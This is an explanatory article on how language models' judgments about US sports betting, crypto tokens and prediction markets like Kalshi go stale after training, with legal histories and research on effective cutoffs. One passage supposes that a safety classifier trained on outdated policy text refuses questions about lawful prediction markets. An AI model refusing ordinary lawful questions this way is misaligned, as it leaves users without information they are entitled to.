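# Crypto, sports betting and prediction markets: changing law and AI judgments fixed at training

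## What does it mean for a model's verdict on a financial product to be frozen?

A frozen verdict is a judgment that a model goes on repeating after the facts behind it have changed. A large language model gets both its facts and its habits of judgment from training, and its training text contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Its judgments about sports betting, cryptocurrency and prediction markets can become outdated because United States law on these products has changed within a few years, in some cases more than once.

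Suppose someone in Maryland asks a chatbot in December 2026, "Is Kalshi a scam, and may I use it where I live?" Kalshi is an American prediction market, an exchange on which people trade contracts on future events. In *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, Vladeck describes it at its simplest as an app for betting on whether particular things will happen, such as a team winning a football game. The chatbot could answer "yes" or "no", which would satisfy many users, but either answer would combine four different judgments.

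### The four parts of the answer

One part of the verdict is a factual claim about whether people may lawfully offer or use a product in a given place on a given date. Without the place and the date, the claim is neither true nor false. Federal appeals courts disagree over whether states may enforce their betting laws against Kalshi, and the dispute was still active in December 2026. *6th Circ. Leaves Ohio, Tenn. Win Against Kalshi Intact* (Perera, 2026) reports that the full Sixth Circuit declined on 1 December to revisit a ruling in favour of the two states. Kalshi is overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives. But an exchange may list a new contract by certifying for itself that the contract complies with the rules, and according to the National Law Review's *Prediction Markets Overview*, this does not amount to CFTC approval. It therefore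 does not follow that a product is legal because the CFTC regulates it.

Someone who calls a product a "scam" is also judging its legitimacy, meaning whether it deserves acceptance on grounds such as fairness, honesty, harm and consent, whatever the law says. A person who thinks sports betting does more harm than good will think so on both sides of a state border, and a court ruling gives that person no reason to change their mind.

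Taken literally, "scam" means fraud, which is getting money or property by deliberately deceiving someone about something that matters to their decision. Someone who calls Kalshi a scam is therefore alleging that somebody there took customers' money by lying to them. A licensed firm can still cheat its customers, while an exchange that lacks a state licence but pays out as promised may be breaking gambling law without defrauding anyone.

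Finally, the model chooses whether to help, warn or refuse. This choice doesn't follow automatically from its other judgments. The model might decline to explain a lawful product, or explain an unlawful one to someone who only wants to know what the law is.

These four judgments become outdated at different rates. A court can overturn the claim about legal status in a day without changing whether a contract pays as advertised. Someone who reads only "yes, it's a scam" cannot tell which of the judgments is outdated, or whether the model ever separated them.

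### The three products

A sportsbook is a bookmaker that sets odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets. State gambling authorities regulate it. At American odds of −110, a customer stakes $110 to win $100 and has to win 110 of every 210 bets, or 52.4 percent, to break even. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, the customer loses an average of $5 per $110 bet (0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $110), or about 4.5 percent of the stake. If the bookmaker offers −110 on both teams and takes one $110 bet on each, it collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10 whichever team wins.

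An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. City Journal explains that contracts on Kalshi pay one dollar and are priced between 1 and 99 cents. If a buyer pays 40 cents, another trader puts up the remaining 60 cents on the opposite outcome. The buyer gains 60 cents if the event happens and loses 40 if it does not. If the true probability of the event is *p*, the buyer's expected profit is *p* − 0.40 dollars per contract, so the buyer breaks even when the probability is 40 percent, or somewhat more after fees.

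The two products convert into each other easily. A 40-cent contract offers the same payoff as a bet at +150 (stake $100 to win $150), and a −110 bet corresponds to a contract at about 52 cents. This is much of what the lawsuits are about. The companies argue that their users trade with one another, much as on a stock market, while states reply that the bet is the same bet, as CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws* sets out. (Vladeck adds that Kalshi itself sometimes takes part in the trades.)

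A crypto token is an entry in a shared digital ledger that its holder can transfer with a secret key. It usually has no settlement date or fixed payout, so the holder's gain or loss depends on what the next buyer will pay. Tokens range from bitcoin, which has no issuing company, to those whose creators promise buyers a stake in a project, so a blanket judgment on "crypto" covers very different things.

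The law can become more permissive or more restrictive after a model is trained. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal statute that had stopped most states from legalizing sports betting, and a model trained on older text would still describe it as illegal in many states that now license it. In November 2026 the law became more restrictive in Maryland, when the Fourth Circuit allowed the state to enforce its sports betting laws against Kalshi. A model whose training text ended that summer, a few months after a different appeals court had sided with the company, could tell a user in Maryland that federal law overrides the state's. Making models more permissive about gambling in general would correct the first error but make the second one worse.

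### Where a model stores a judgment

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a model learns them from naturally occurring text, instructions and preferences. The text comes first, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining gives the model tendencies to continue sentences about Kalshi in certain ways, formed by everything in the training set that mentioned it. These tendencies are not stored as a dated file that somebody could open and correct. The training set may contain a few dozen articles about a ruling from last month, but years of columns, complaints and law-firm memos written under the earlier rules.

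The evidence that older material prevails because there is more of it is still indirect. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) offers this as a hypothesis, tested only by comparing models of different sizes and families. Its firmer result concerns cases where a model has stored both versions of a fact. The study tested four small open models on 8,746 cases in which one holder of a post, such as a chief executive or head of state, had replaced another. Among the cases where a model could produce the newer name, it still preferred the older one in 4 to 10 percent, depending on the model. Putting a date before the question brought out the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicts. Some outdated answers therefore come from a preference between two stored facts, and adding the new fact to the training text will not by itself fix them.

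After pretraining, companies train the model further on sample answers and on comparisons in which people, or other AI systems, choose the better of two replies. In this stage, called post-training, the model learns what tone to use and when to warn or refuse. If raters in 2023 had consistently preferred answers that opened with a warning whenever crypto came up, the model would have learned to give that warning habitually. The habit would not depend on the law in 2023, so a later change in the law would not alter it.

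A side result from Pęzik and colleagues shows how much these habits can vary. They asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and told each to answer "I don't know" when it lacked the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined or evaded 99 percent of the questions about events after the last drop in its knowledge. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller Google model, did so for 13 percent and mostly gave wrong answers. Two models can therefore lack the same facts and respond quite differently, though size probably accounts for part of the gap. These refusals were for lack of knowledge and had nothing to do with gambling.

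Pretraining and post-training leave separate traces in a model's sense of the present, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They measured this sense in two ways. They gave the model the opening "In 2019 there", varying the year, and recorded the year from which it stopped preferring "was" to "is" or "will". They also asked it what year it was. The verb-tense year formed during pretraining, while the declared year settled only in post-training. Before post-training, one small model's answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years; afterwards it answered 2023 every time. When the prompt stated a different year, the declared year changed to match in 94.6 percent of trials and the verb-tense year in 1.7 percent. A model told that it is December 2026 can therefore repeat the date correctly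 and still write as if it were an earlier year.

A verdict can also be frozen in two places outside the main model's weights, in a safety classifier and in the policy text behind it. Many companies run safety classifiers, which are separate programs that read a user's question or the draft answer and decide whether to let it through. Engineers train them on examples labelled "allowed" or "not allowed", and the labellers follow the policy text, the written rules on what the model may help with. If that text had classed prediction markets as illegal gambling, the classifier would have learned to block questions and answers about them, and a user might be refused even though the main model could have described the law correctly.

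The judgment stored in the main model's weights changes only if the company retrains the model or edits the weights in some more delicate way. The company can swap a classifier or loosen its threshold without changing the main model, although a new classifier needs newly labelled examples. It can also rewrite the policy text without any training, but the new text affects behaviour only if someone relabels the examples and trains on them, the company puts the policy in the model's instructions, or a classifier reads the policy each time it runs. The company can also give the model the current date or documents from a web search when it answers. This doesn't change the stored judgment, but it gives the model information to weigh against it.

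### Stated and effective cutoffs

The cutoff a company publishes for a model is a poor guide to how old the model's information on a given subject is. This finding goes back to *Dated Data* by Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), who defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model matches best. They collected monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and took the effective cutoff to be the month with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text.

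The method returned March 2020 for models trained on the Pile, a collection whose makers deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to the training data. New web crawls contain many old pages, and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. As a result, over 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training set came from versions older than 2023. The researchers give the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model advertised as current to 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022. They measured sources rather than subjects, but the same mechanism can affect betting law, because web pages explaining the old rules stay online after the rules change.

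Later work by van Adrichem and colleagues found a larger gap. They assembled these Wikipedia-based estimates for 13 open models, five of them newly computed, and the estimates were 2.71 years from the training cutoff on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, the estimate was May 2019. The verb-tense year was 0.85 years from the cutoff on average. The Stanford group treats the larger figure as the error of a method for guessing cutoffs. On the reading Cheng's group intended, the gap is real, because a model can have seen text from 2023 and still fit the 2019 version of Wikipedia best. All 13 models have cutoffs of 2023 or earlier, and the method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so the results are weak evidence about the closed commercial models that most people use.

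Pęzik and colleagues looked for the dates at which the accuracy of a model's answers about news suddenly drops. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has a declared cutoff of July 2024, accuracy dropped in September 2023, and the model's own answer when asked for its cutoff was September 2021. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but doesn't reflect the first. Part of the first drop may be due to the model declining more questions about that period. Even so, a user who asked it about a 2024 betting law would have been relying on thinner knowledge than the declared cutoff suggests.

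*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses the term "post-cutoff staleness" for cases where a rule changed after a model's training cutoff and the model applies the old one. A verdict can also stay frozen when the training text did include the change. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the result, including several released in 2026. At least 20 could state the new arrangement when the question mentioned the reform. When the question only asked which province an old address belongs to, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of cases. Two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did so in about half, while the seven other Claude models that knew of the reform did so in 10 percent or fewer.

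Including a date helped, but its position mattered. With step-by-step reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of answers. With reasoning on and "as of" a given month written into the question, seven of eight models never named the old province alone. People do not usually include such a phrase in their questions, and the Marylander's question about Kalshi has no date.

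A province is a simpler matter than the legal status of an exchange in litigation, and a question that names an abolished district partly prompts the old answer. Phan and Nguyen also did not examine the training data, so their results leave open why the models' answers follow the old map.

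## How did sports betting become legal in much of the United States?

In the early 1990s nearly every American state prohibited betting on sports. Congress made those bans hard to change in 1992 by passing the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA). Many states had legalized lotteries and casinos over the previous decades, and the law's supporters worried that sports betting would be next. One of its sponsors, Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey, a former professional basketball player, argued that it would protect the integrity of sport.

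The majority opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) describes two central rules in PASPA. States could not operate, promote, license or authorize betting on competitive sports, and private operators could not run such betting under a state law that allowed it. The attorney general and the sports leagues could sue to stop violations, but PASPA did not make it a federal crime to place or take a bet. Congress's budget office estimated that the law would cost the federal government nothing.

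Delaware, Montana, Nevada and Oregon already allowed some form of sports betting and kept it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association (2018)* (2019). Only Nevada had sports betting in casinos; the other three had sports lotteries or pools. Congress also gave New Jersey one year to legalize sports betting in Atlantic City, but the state did not do so in time.

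### New Jersey's two attempts

New Jersey changed its position about two decades later, when Atlantic City's casinos were losing business to competitors. Voters amended the state constitution in 2011, and in 2012 the legislature authorized sports betting at casinos and racetracks. The major professional leagues and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sports, sued under PASPA and won. The federal appeals court for the region, the Third Circuit, reasoned in 2013 that PASPA did not order the states to do anything. The judges thought a state could still repeal its own ban, because repealing a ban is not the same as authorizing the activity. The federal government took the same view when it urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, and the Court declined in 2014.

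The legislature took up the suggestion in 2014 with a law that on its face only repealed parts of the old ban. The repeal applied to bettors aged 21 or over at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos, but not to bets on New Jersey college teams or college events held in the state. The leagues sued again, and this time the full Third Circuit held that such a selective repeal amounted to authorization. It did not say how complete a repeal would have to be to avoid violating PASPA. On 27 June 2017, the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, according to its case summary, *Murphy, Governor of NJ v. NCAA* (2017).

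### The anti-commandeering argument

New Jersey won on 14 May 2018. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion rests on the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from giving orders to state legislatures.

Alito first considered what PASPA required. The leagues argued that a state "authorizes" betting only if it actively grants somebody the right to offer it. Alito replied that people speak of a state authorizing an activity only when it would otherwise be restricted. Nobody would say that a state authorizes its residents to brush their teeth, but a state that lifts a ban on bookmaking gives bookmakers a right they lacked. On this reading, PASPA forced states to keep their old bans. Alito added that the statute would be unconstitutional even on the leagues' narrower reading.

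The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and reserves the rest to the states, and the list includes no power to command state governments. Congress may regulate individuals and companies, so it could itself forbid anyone to take sports bets, but it may not order a state legislature to forbid them. The Court had already applied this rule in *New York v. United States* (1992), to a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997), to a law that made local police run background checks on handgun buyers. Alito also argued that if Congress can act through the states, voters cannot tell whom to blame for an unpopular law, and Congress need not weigh the cost of enforcing it.

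The leagues replied that the laws in those two cases had required states to act, while PASPA only barred them from acting. Alito thought this distinction was empty. He imagined a statute ordering states with legal sports betting to criminalize it and the remaining states to keep their bans. Only the first group would have to change its laws, but Congress would be dictating state law in both.

The leagues and the federal government also defended PASPA as ordinary preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Alito answered that preemption requires a federal law that regulates private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. PASPA's ban on state authorization gave companies no federal right to take bets, and a company that opened a sportsbook without state permission would not have violated it. Only a state could violate the ban, which made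 it a direct command to the states.

The Court still had to decide whether PASPA's separate rule against private operators could stand. Seven justices agreed that Congress had commandeered the states, but only six agreed that the whole statute had to fall. Alito argued that the rule against private operators made no sense alone, because it would make betting unlawful under federal law only where a state had chosen to allow it. Other federal gambling laws do the opposite. Running a gambling business, for example, is a federal crime only if it breaks state or local law. Justice Stephen Breyer, one of the three who disagreed on this point, thought Congress might have wanted the rule as a backup in case the ban on state authorization was struck down. If his view had prevailed, states could have authorized sportsbooks, but the leagues could still have sued the companies running them.

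### What the ruling left to the states

*Murphy* removed a federal obstacle to state legislation but did not itself legalize sports betting. Bookmaking that was illegal under Texas law before the ruling remained illegal afterward. Alito wrote that Congress could regulate sports betting directly, but that otherwise "each State is free to act on its own". The common summary that the Supreme Court legalized sports betting in 2018 is therefore wrong, and it misleads people in states that kept their bans.

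New Jersey moved quickly, and its first online sportsbook opened that August. Most other states had to pass a law, write rules and issue licences first. Fox Sports dates legal betting to August 2018 in West Virginia, January 2021 in Virginia and January 2024 in Vermont. The date for a single state can also depend on whether one counts the signing of the law or the start of betting. According to Foley & Lardner's *Online Sports Betting Tracker* (2026), Arizona's governor signed its law on 15 April 2021, but online betting did not start until 9 September. For almost five months, Arizona had legalized sports betting but nobody there could use a licensed betting app.

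Track360's *US Sports Betting Legal States Tracker 2026* (2026), published by a vendor to the industry, counts 39 states and the District of Columbia with a legal market and 11 states without one. The newest market, Missouri's, opened on 1 December 2025. *Where Is Sports Betting Legal?* (2026) lists 31 states, plus the District of Columbia, with live mobile or online betting on 27 January 2026. By these counts, eight states had legal betting but no statewide mobile market, including North Dakota, South Dakota and Wisconsin. Wisconsin legalized online betting in April 2026, although Fox Sports still listed the launch as pending.

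The 11 states without legal betting include the country's two most populous, California and Texas, as well as Georgia, Oklahoma and Utah. Utah's constitution prohibits all gambling. In Oklahoma, the tribes and the executive branch disagree about how betting would work and who would get the licences, according to the National Council on Problem Gambling's *States That Considered Sports Betting in 2025*. In Texas, legalization failed in 2023 and 2025, and Legal Sports Report's *Sports Betting States* reports no promising leads for 2027.

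The rules also differ among states where betting is legal. Track360 notes that Nevada customers still have to register in person before betting online, and that in Florida all online betting runs through a single tribal operator. Vermont and Wyoming have only online betting. Someone who asks whether they can bet from home needs these details as well as whether betting is legal in their state.

### Correct answers in 2017, 2019 and 2026

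New Jersey and Texas show how much the correct answer to "Is sports betting legal here?" depends on the place and the year. The table gives short correct answers.

| Year | New Jersey | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | No. Federal courts have blocked the state's 2014 law under PASPA, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review the case. | No. State law prohibits it, and PASPA stops the state from authorizing it. |
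| 2019 | Yes, with a sportsbook that the state licenses, in person or online. | No. State law prohibits it, but the legislature is now free to change that. |
| 2026 | Yes, with a sportsbook that the state licenses, in person or online. | No. State law still prohibits it, and attempts to legalize it failed in 2023 and 2025. |

Sports betting became legal in New Jersey and has remained so. By 2025 the state's sportsbooks were earning more than $1 billion a year, according to American Gaming Association figures in Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025*. In Texas, sports betting remained illegal, but the reason changed. A Texan who consulted a model still relying on PASPA in 2026 would get a correct answer about whether sports betting is legal there, but a misleading one about whether the state could legalize it.

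Sports betting law varies by state, so neither "legal" nor "illegal" was correct for the whole country in any of these years. Nevada allowed sports betting in 2017, and Texas, California and nine other states prohibit it in 2026.

The Court let states legalize sports betting, and each state that did so chose its own date and terms. State-by-state legalization is harder for a language model to learn than a single national change would have been. A model can learn about *Murphy* from one heavily reported ruling, but it has to learn each state's current law separately, probably from much thinner coverage in the smaller states. Any training cutoff since 2018 also falls partway through the process. A model whose training text ended in mid-2025 could describe *Murphy* accurately and still wrongly tell someone in Missouri that they have no legal sportsbook.

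### India's ban on online money games

India has moved in the other direction. Its Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025 prohibits all online money games nationwide, including sports betting, and makes no exception for games of skill, which Indian gambling law had traditionally protected. Mint's *Gaming firm flags rise of illegal offshore operators before SC* reports that the companies challenging the ban include operators of online rummy, fantasy sports and online carrom (a tabletop game). The industry operated openly before the ban. One investment firm, cited by Mint, estimated that online real-money games brought in $2.4 billion in revenue in 2023–24, or 63 percent of all gaming revenue in India.

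The ban came into force only on 1 May 2026, according to Legal 500's *SC Dismisses Review Petitions Against Tamil Nadu And Karnataka Gaming Ban Judgments* (2026), although companies were already challenging the Act in court in August 2025.

India's Supreme Court had not ruled on the Act's validity by late November 2026. It had taken over the challenges from three high courts in September 2025 and agreed in August 2026 to give them a final hearing. On 19 November Head Digital Works, which runs the A23 Rummy platform, asked for an early hearing on whether Parliament may ban all online money games without distinguishing games of skill from games of chance. The company told the judges that its business remained shut. The court listed the matter for 2 December.

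Some Indian states had passed their own bans, whose legal status changed several times. Tamil Nadu extended its gambling ban to online rummy and poker in 2021, and the Madras High Court struck the extension down that August. The state passed a new law in 2022, and in November 2023 the same court ruled that it did not cover rummy and poker. On 27 May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed both decisions, along with a similar one from Karnataka, and on 15 October it refused to reconsider. It ruled mainly on the ground that the legal protection for games of skill does not extend to betting on them. It also relied on the states' power over public order, which it read to include social and economic disturbances as well as riots (Shrivastava, 2026, *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To*). The ruling does not settle the challenge to the national Act, because it concerned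 the powers of the states, not Parliament.

A model trained on text up to early 2024 would have learned that a court had removed online rummy from Tamil Nadu's ban and that real-money gaming was a thriving Indian business. Unless it looked up the current law, it could tell a user in Tamil Nadu that playing rummy online for money is lawful. The user might find nothing on their phone to contradict this. Head Digital Works says that illegal offshore operators are booming, and SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law* (2026) reports that a campaign group has given the court a list of 2,000 apps that the group says still offer betting and gambling. Head Digital Works and the campaign group are both parties to the litigation and have reason to stress the problem, but if they are even partly right, an app that still accepts deposits in India may well be illegal.

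## How did the legal standing of cryptocurrency change?

Federal law has never banned Americans from buying bitcoin, so no single ruling removed a major legal obstacle for crypto, as *Murphy* did for sports betting. The American dispute was about which existing laws applied to tokens and the companies that sold them. For most of the past decade, the main question was whether a token is a security, the legal category that includes shares and bonds.

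A company that sells securities to the public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. To register, it must tell buyers about its finances, managers and risks. A platform where people trade securities generally has to register too. These duties don't apply to a commodity such as wheat or gold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, can sue over fraud or manipulation in the market for the commodity itself, but it doesn't supervise everyday purchases.

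### The Howey test

Congress listed the "investment contract" among many kinds of security in its statutes but did not define it. The Supreme Court defined it in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). A Florida company had sold strips of its citrus groves together with service contracts, under which the company managed the land and shared the profits with the buyers. The buyers wanted a return on their money and did not plan to farm the land themselves. The Court held that the whole arrangement was a security, although land by itself is not.

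Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. Courts have since found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and warehouse receipts for Scotch whisky, according to the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026).

Suppose a startup sells tokens at one dollar each and promises to spend the money building a network that will make the tokens valuable. The buyers depend on the startup's work, so the sale probably meets the test. Someone who buys bitcoin doesn't depend on a company in this way. The difficult cases are those in between, such as when a company launches a network that later runs without it.

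The test determines which regulator is in charge and what sellers must disclose, but not whether anyone has committed fraud. The Supreme Court said in 1982 that Congress did not intend the securities laws to provide a remedy for all fraud. Someone who lies to sell a token that is not a security may still be committing fraud under other laws.

### Spot bitcoin funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A spot bitcoin ETF holds bitcoin itself, so people can invest in bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account. A stock exchange generally needs the SEC's approval to list a new kind of fund. The SEC received the first application to register such a crypto fund in July 2013, and for the next ten years it refused every proposal to list a spot bitcoin ETF.

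The SEC rejected each of these spot bitcoin funds because the exchange had not shown that its rules were designed to prevent fraud and manipulation, as the law requires. To satisfy the SEC, the exchange needed an agreement to share trading data with a related, regulated market of "significant size", so that investigators could trace a manipulator. The SEC asked whether someone trying to manipulate the fund would probably have to trade on that market, and whether the fund's own trading was unlikely to dominate prices there.

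In April and May 2022, however, the SEC approved two funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a set price on a later date. The futures traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which the CFTC regulates. That summer the SEC refused to let the investment firm Grayscale turn its bitcoin trust into an ETF, and Grayscale sued. The trust held 3.4 percent of all bitcoin. Its shares sold for as much as 30 percent less than the bitcoin they represented, partly because the trust could not continuously create and redeem shares as an ETF can.

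On 29 August 2023, Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit held in *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023) that the SEC's refusal to allow the listing of Grayscale's spot bitcoin fund was arbitrary. The SEC had treated similar products differently without adequately explaining why. Grayscale had shown that bitcoin's spot and futures prices were 99.9 percent correlated, and the SEC did not dispute the figure. The exchange that wanted to list Grayscale's fund also had the same data-sharing agreement with the CME as the exchanges listing the futures funds. If the CME could detect manipulation affecting a futures fund, the SEC needed to explain why the CME could not do the same for a spot fund.

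The SEC answered that correlation does not prove causation. Rao accepted the principle but pointed out that traders price bitcoin futures based on an index of spot prices, so there was an obvious reason for the two to move together. She also found that the SEC had applied its test unevenly, calling evidence about which market moved first "unnecessary" for the futures funds but "central" for spot funds.

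The SEC also worried about the size of Grayscale's trust, which was worth about $30 billion, while open bitcoin futures contracts on the CME came to about $1.7 billion. The court replied that the trust owned no futures and could affect their price only by moving the price of bitcoin. According to one comment in the record, bitcoin trading averaged about $45 billion a day, and the SEC had not claimed that the trust, which held 3.4 percent of the bitcoin supply, could dominate such a market.

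The ruling was narrower than headlines suggested. As Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) stresses, the judges did not decide whether the "significant size" test was lawful. They also did not order the SEC to approve anything, so the agency could in theory have refused again with better reasons. Instead, it approved 11 spot bitcoin funds on 10 January 2024, and its chair, Gary Gensler, said this was not an endorsement of bitcoin.

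Before 2024, Americans could already buy bitcoin on crypto exchanges and shares in bitcoin futures funds. That year the SEC approved one more kind of bitcoin fund, which mattered to people who wanted bitcoin in a brokerage or retirement account, but the approval did not legalize bitcoin itself. A model whose training text ended in 2023 could give such a person the outdated answer that no American fund of this kind exists, though its answer on whether people may own bitcoin would still be correct.

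### The SEC's change of course in 2025

While the SEC was rejecting bitcoin funds, it was also suing crypto companies. It had first applied the Howey test to tokens in 2017, in a report on an investor-run fund called The DAO, and then set out its views mostly through lawsuits. Critics, including some of its own commissioners, called this "regulation by enforcement". In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, for operating without registration. The complaint described several tokens as securities, including Solana's SOL and Cardano's ADA. In March 2024 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

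The SEC changed its approach to crypto under Donald Trump. On 21 January 2025, the day after he took office, the agency's acting chair set up a Crypto Task Force to draw clearer regulatory lines. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase that February and its case against Binance, another large exchange, in May. It said it dropped the Coinbase case as part of its effort to reform crypto regulation and had not reassessed the merits of its claims. The dismissal left no ruling that Coinbase had been right about the law. Claims that the SEC lost to Coinbase, or that the case is still pending, are therefore wrong.

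Federal agencies pulled back more on registration than on fraud. They were still bringing cases over crypto fraud and Ponzi schemes in 2026, according to Mondaq's *SEC Publishes The Long-Awaited Regulation Crypto Assets Proposed Rules* (2026).

### A statute for stablecoins

Congress has decided that some stablecoins are not securities. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its price steady, usually at one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, covers "payment stablecoins", which issuers generally must buy back for a fixed amount of money. These coins are not securities if their issuer has permission under the Act. Only certain types of American issuer, such as a subsidiary of an insured bank, can obtain permission, and they may not pay holders interest merely for holding the coins. Other stablecoins may still be securities, depending on how they work.

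The bill had stalled in the Senate ten weeks earlier. ABA Banking Journal's *Stablecoin legislation hits roadblock in Senate* (2025) reports that a vote to end debate failed on 8 May after Democrats demanded, among other changes, a ban on officials profiting from stablecoin ventures. A model whose training text ended that month could reasonably have described the bill as blocked.

The GENIUS Act takes effect 18 months after enactment, on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after the main federal stablecoin regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first. In March 2026 the SEC described the act as not yet effective.

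### The 2026 classification of tokens

For most other tokens, the current federal position comes from an interpretation the SEC and CFTC issued on 17 March 2026, which took effect six days later. The SEC sorts tokens into five classes, though it says some may fit none or more than one.

A digital commodity gets its value from a working network and from supply and demand. Its buyers do not rely on a central party's management. The SEC lists 16 examples, including bitcoin, ether, SOL, ADA, XRP and Dogecoin. Digital collectibles include digital artworks and most meme coins, which are tokens inspired by jokes or trends. Digital tools, such as tickets and memberships, serve a practical purpose. The SEC does not regard these three classes as securities in themselves. Stablecoins may or may not be securities, and digital securities, such as shares recorded on a blockchain, always are.

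SEC lawyers described SOL and ADA as securities in 2023, but the agency listed both as digital commodities in 2026. The Supreme Court's test had not changed in that time, and Congress had not redefined "security" for these tokens.

The SEC now reconciles the list with Howey by separating a token from the deal in which it is sold. A token that is not a security can still be the subject of an investment contract, just as an orange grove can, if the issuer persuades people to buy it by promising work from which they would reasonably expect to profit. In 2022, a federal judge ruled that LBRY, a small video-sharing company, had sold its token, LBRY Credits, in an unregistered securities offering. In 2026, the SEC classed the token itself as a digital commodity. The ruling and the classification can both be correct, but a model that stored only "LBRY Credits are a security" would miss the distinction.

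The issuer's promises therefore matter a great deal. According to the SEC, buyers can reasonably expect profits when an issuer publishes detailed milestones, a timetable and sources of funding, and explains how holders will gain. Vague promises without a workable plan probably do not create that expectation. Promises made after a sale do not turn that sale into an investment contract, and neither do predictions by enthusiasts unconnected to the issuer.

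Croke Fairchild's *SEC/CFTC Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, criticizes this approach for rewarding issuers who disclose less before a sale. The objection has force, because an issuer who sets out a careful plan may come under securities law while one who offers a slogan and a mascot may not, even though the second issuer's buyers know less about what they are buying. The SEC could answer that people who receive no promise of managerial work are buying something closer to a collectible. That may be the right reading of Howey, but it means buyers can learn very little about whether a token is a good purchase from the fact that it is not a security.

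### The failed bill and the proposed rule

The CLARITY Act would have given tokens a more permanent legal standing. It would have split oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, giving most of it to the CFTC, a much smaller agency. The House passed a version in July 2025 by 294 to 134. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on opening debate, short of the 60 votes needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no.

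Much of the argument over the bill concerned the president's own business. WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that Trump had disclosed that he and his family earned $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in 2025. Republicans added language barring federally elected officials and their spouses from issuing tokens, but Democrats objected that the Justice Department, led by Trump's former lawyer, would enforce it. Community banks opposed the bill because it would have let crypto companies pay rewards on stablecoins, and the banks feared losing the deposits they use to make loans.

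One senator filed a motion that allows another vote, and the GENIUS Act passed after a similar defeat. But the CLARITY Act has less time, because it must start again in the next Congress if it has not become law when the current one ends on 3 January 2027. If the Senate does pass it, the House must still agree to the Senate's changes.

Meanwhile, the SEC published its own proposal, Regulation Crypto Assets, on 18 August 2026. It would let a startup raise up to $5 million over four years by selling tokens without full registration. A second exemption would allow up to $75 million in any 12 months but require more disclosure. An issuer that had finished or permanently stopped the work it promised could file a report, after which the SEC would treat the token as no longer subject to an investment contract. Issuers would still have to follow the rules against fraud and manipulation, according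 to Mondaq's *SEC Seeks Comments On Proposed Crypto Asset Offering Rules* (2026). The SEC took comments until 20 October, and the regulation was still a proposal in the last week of that month.

The proposal treats tokens under securities law in essentially the same way as the CLARITY Act, according to Mondaq's *After The Clarity Act Fails To Advance* (2026). The main difference for anyone relying on it is how long it might last.

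### How easily each change could be reversed

A later administration would find some of these changes much easier to undo than others.

| Change | Made by | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of spot bitcoin ETFs, January 2024 | SEC order | A new SEC proceeding, with reasons that a court can review |
| Classification of tokens, March 2026 | SEC interpretation, with CFTC guidance | A decision by the SEC's commissioners, without prior public comment |
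| Regulation Crypto Assets, if adopted | SEC rule | A new proposal, public comments and a reasoned final rule |
| GENIUS Act, July 2025 | Congress and the president | Another Act of Congress |

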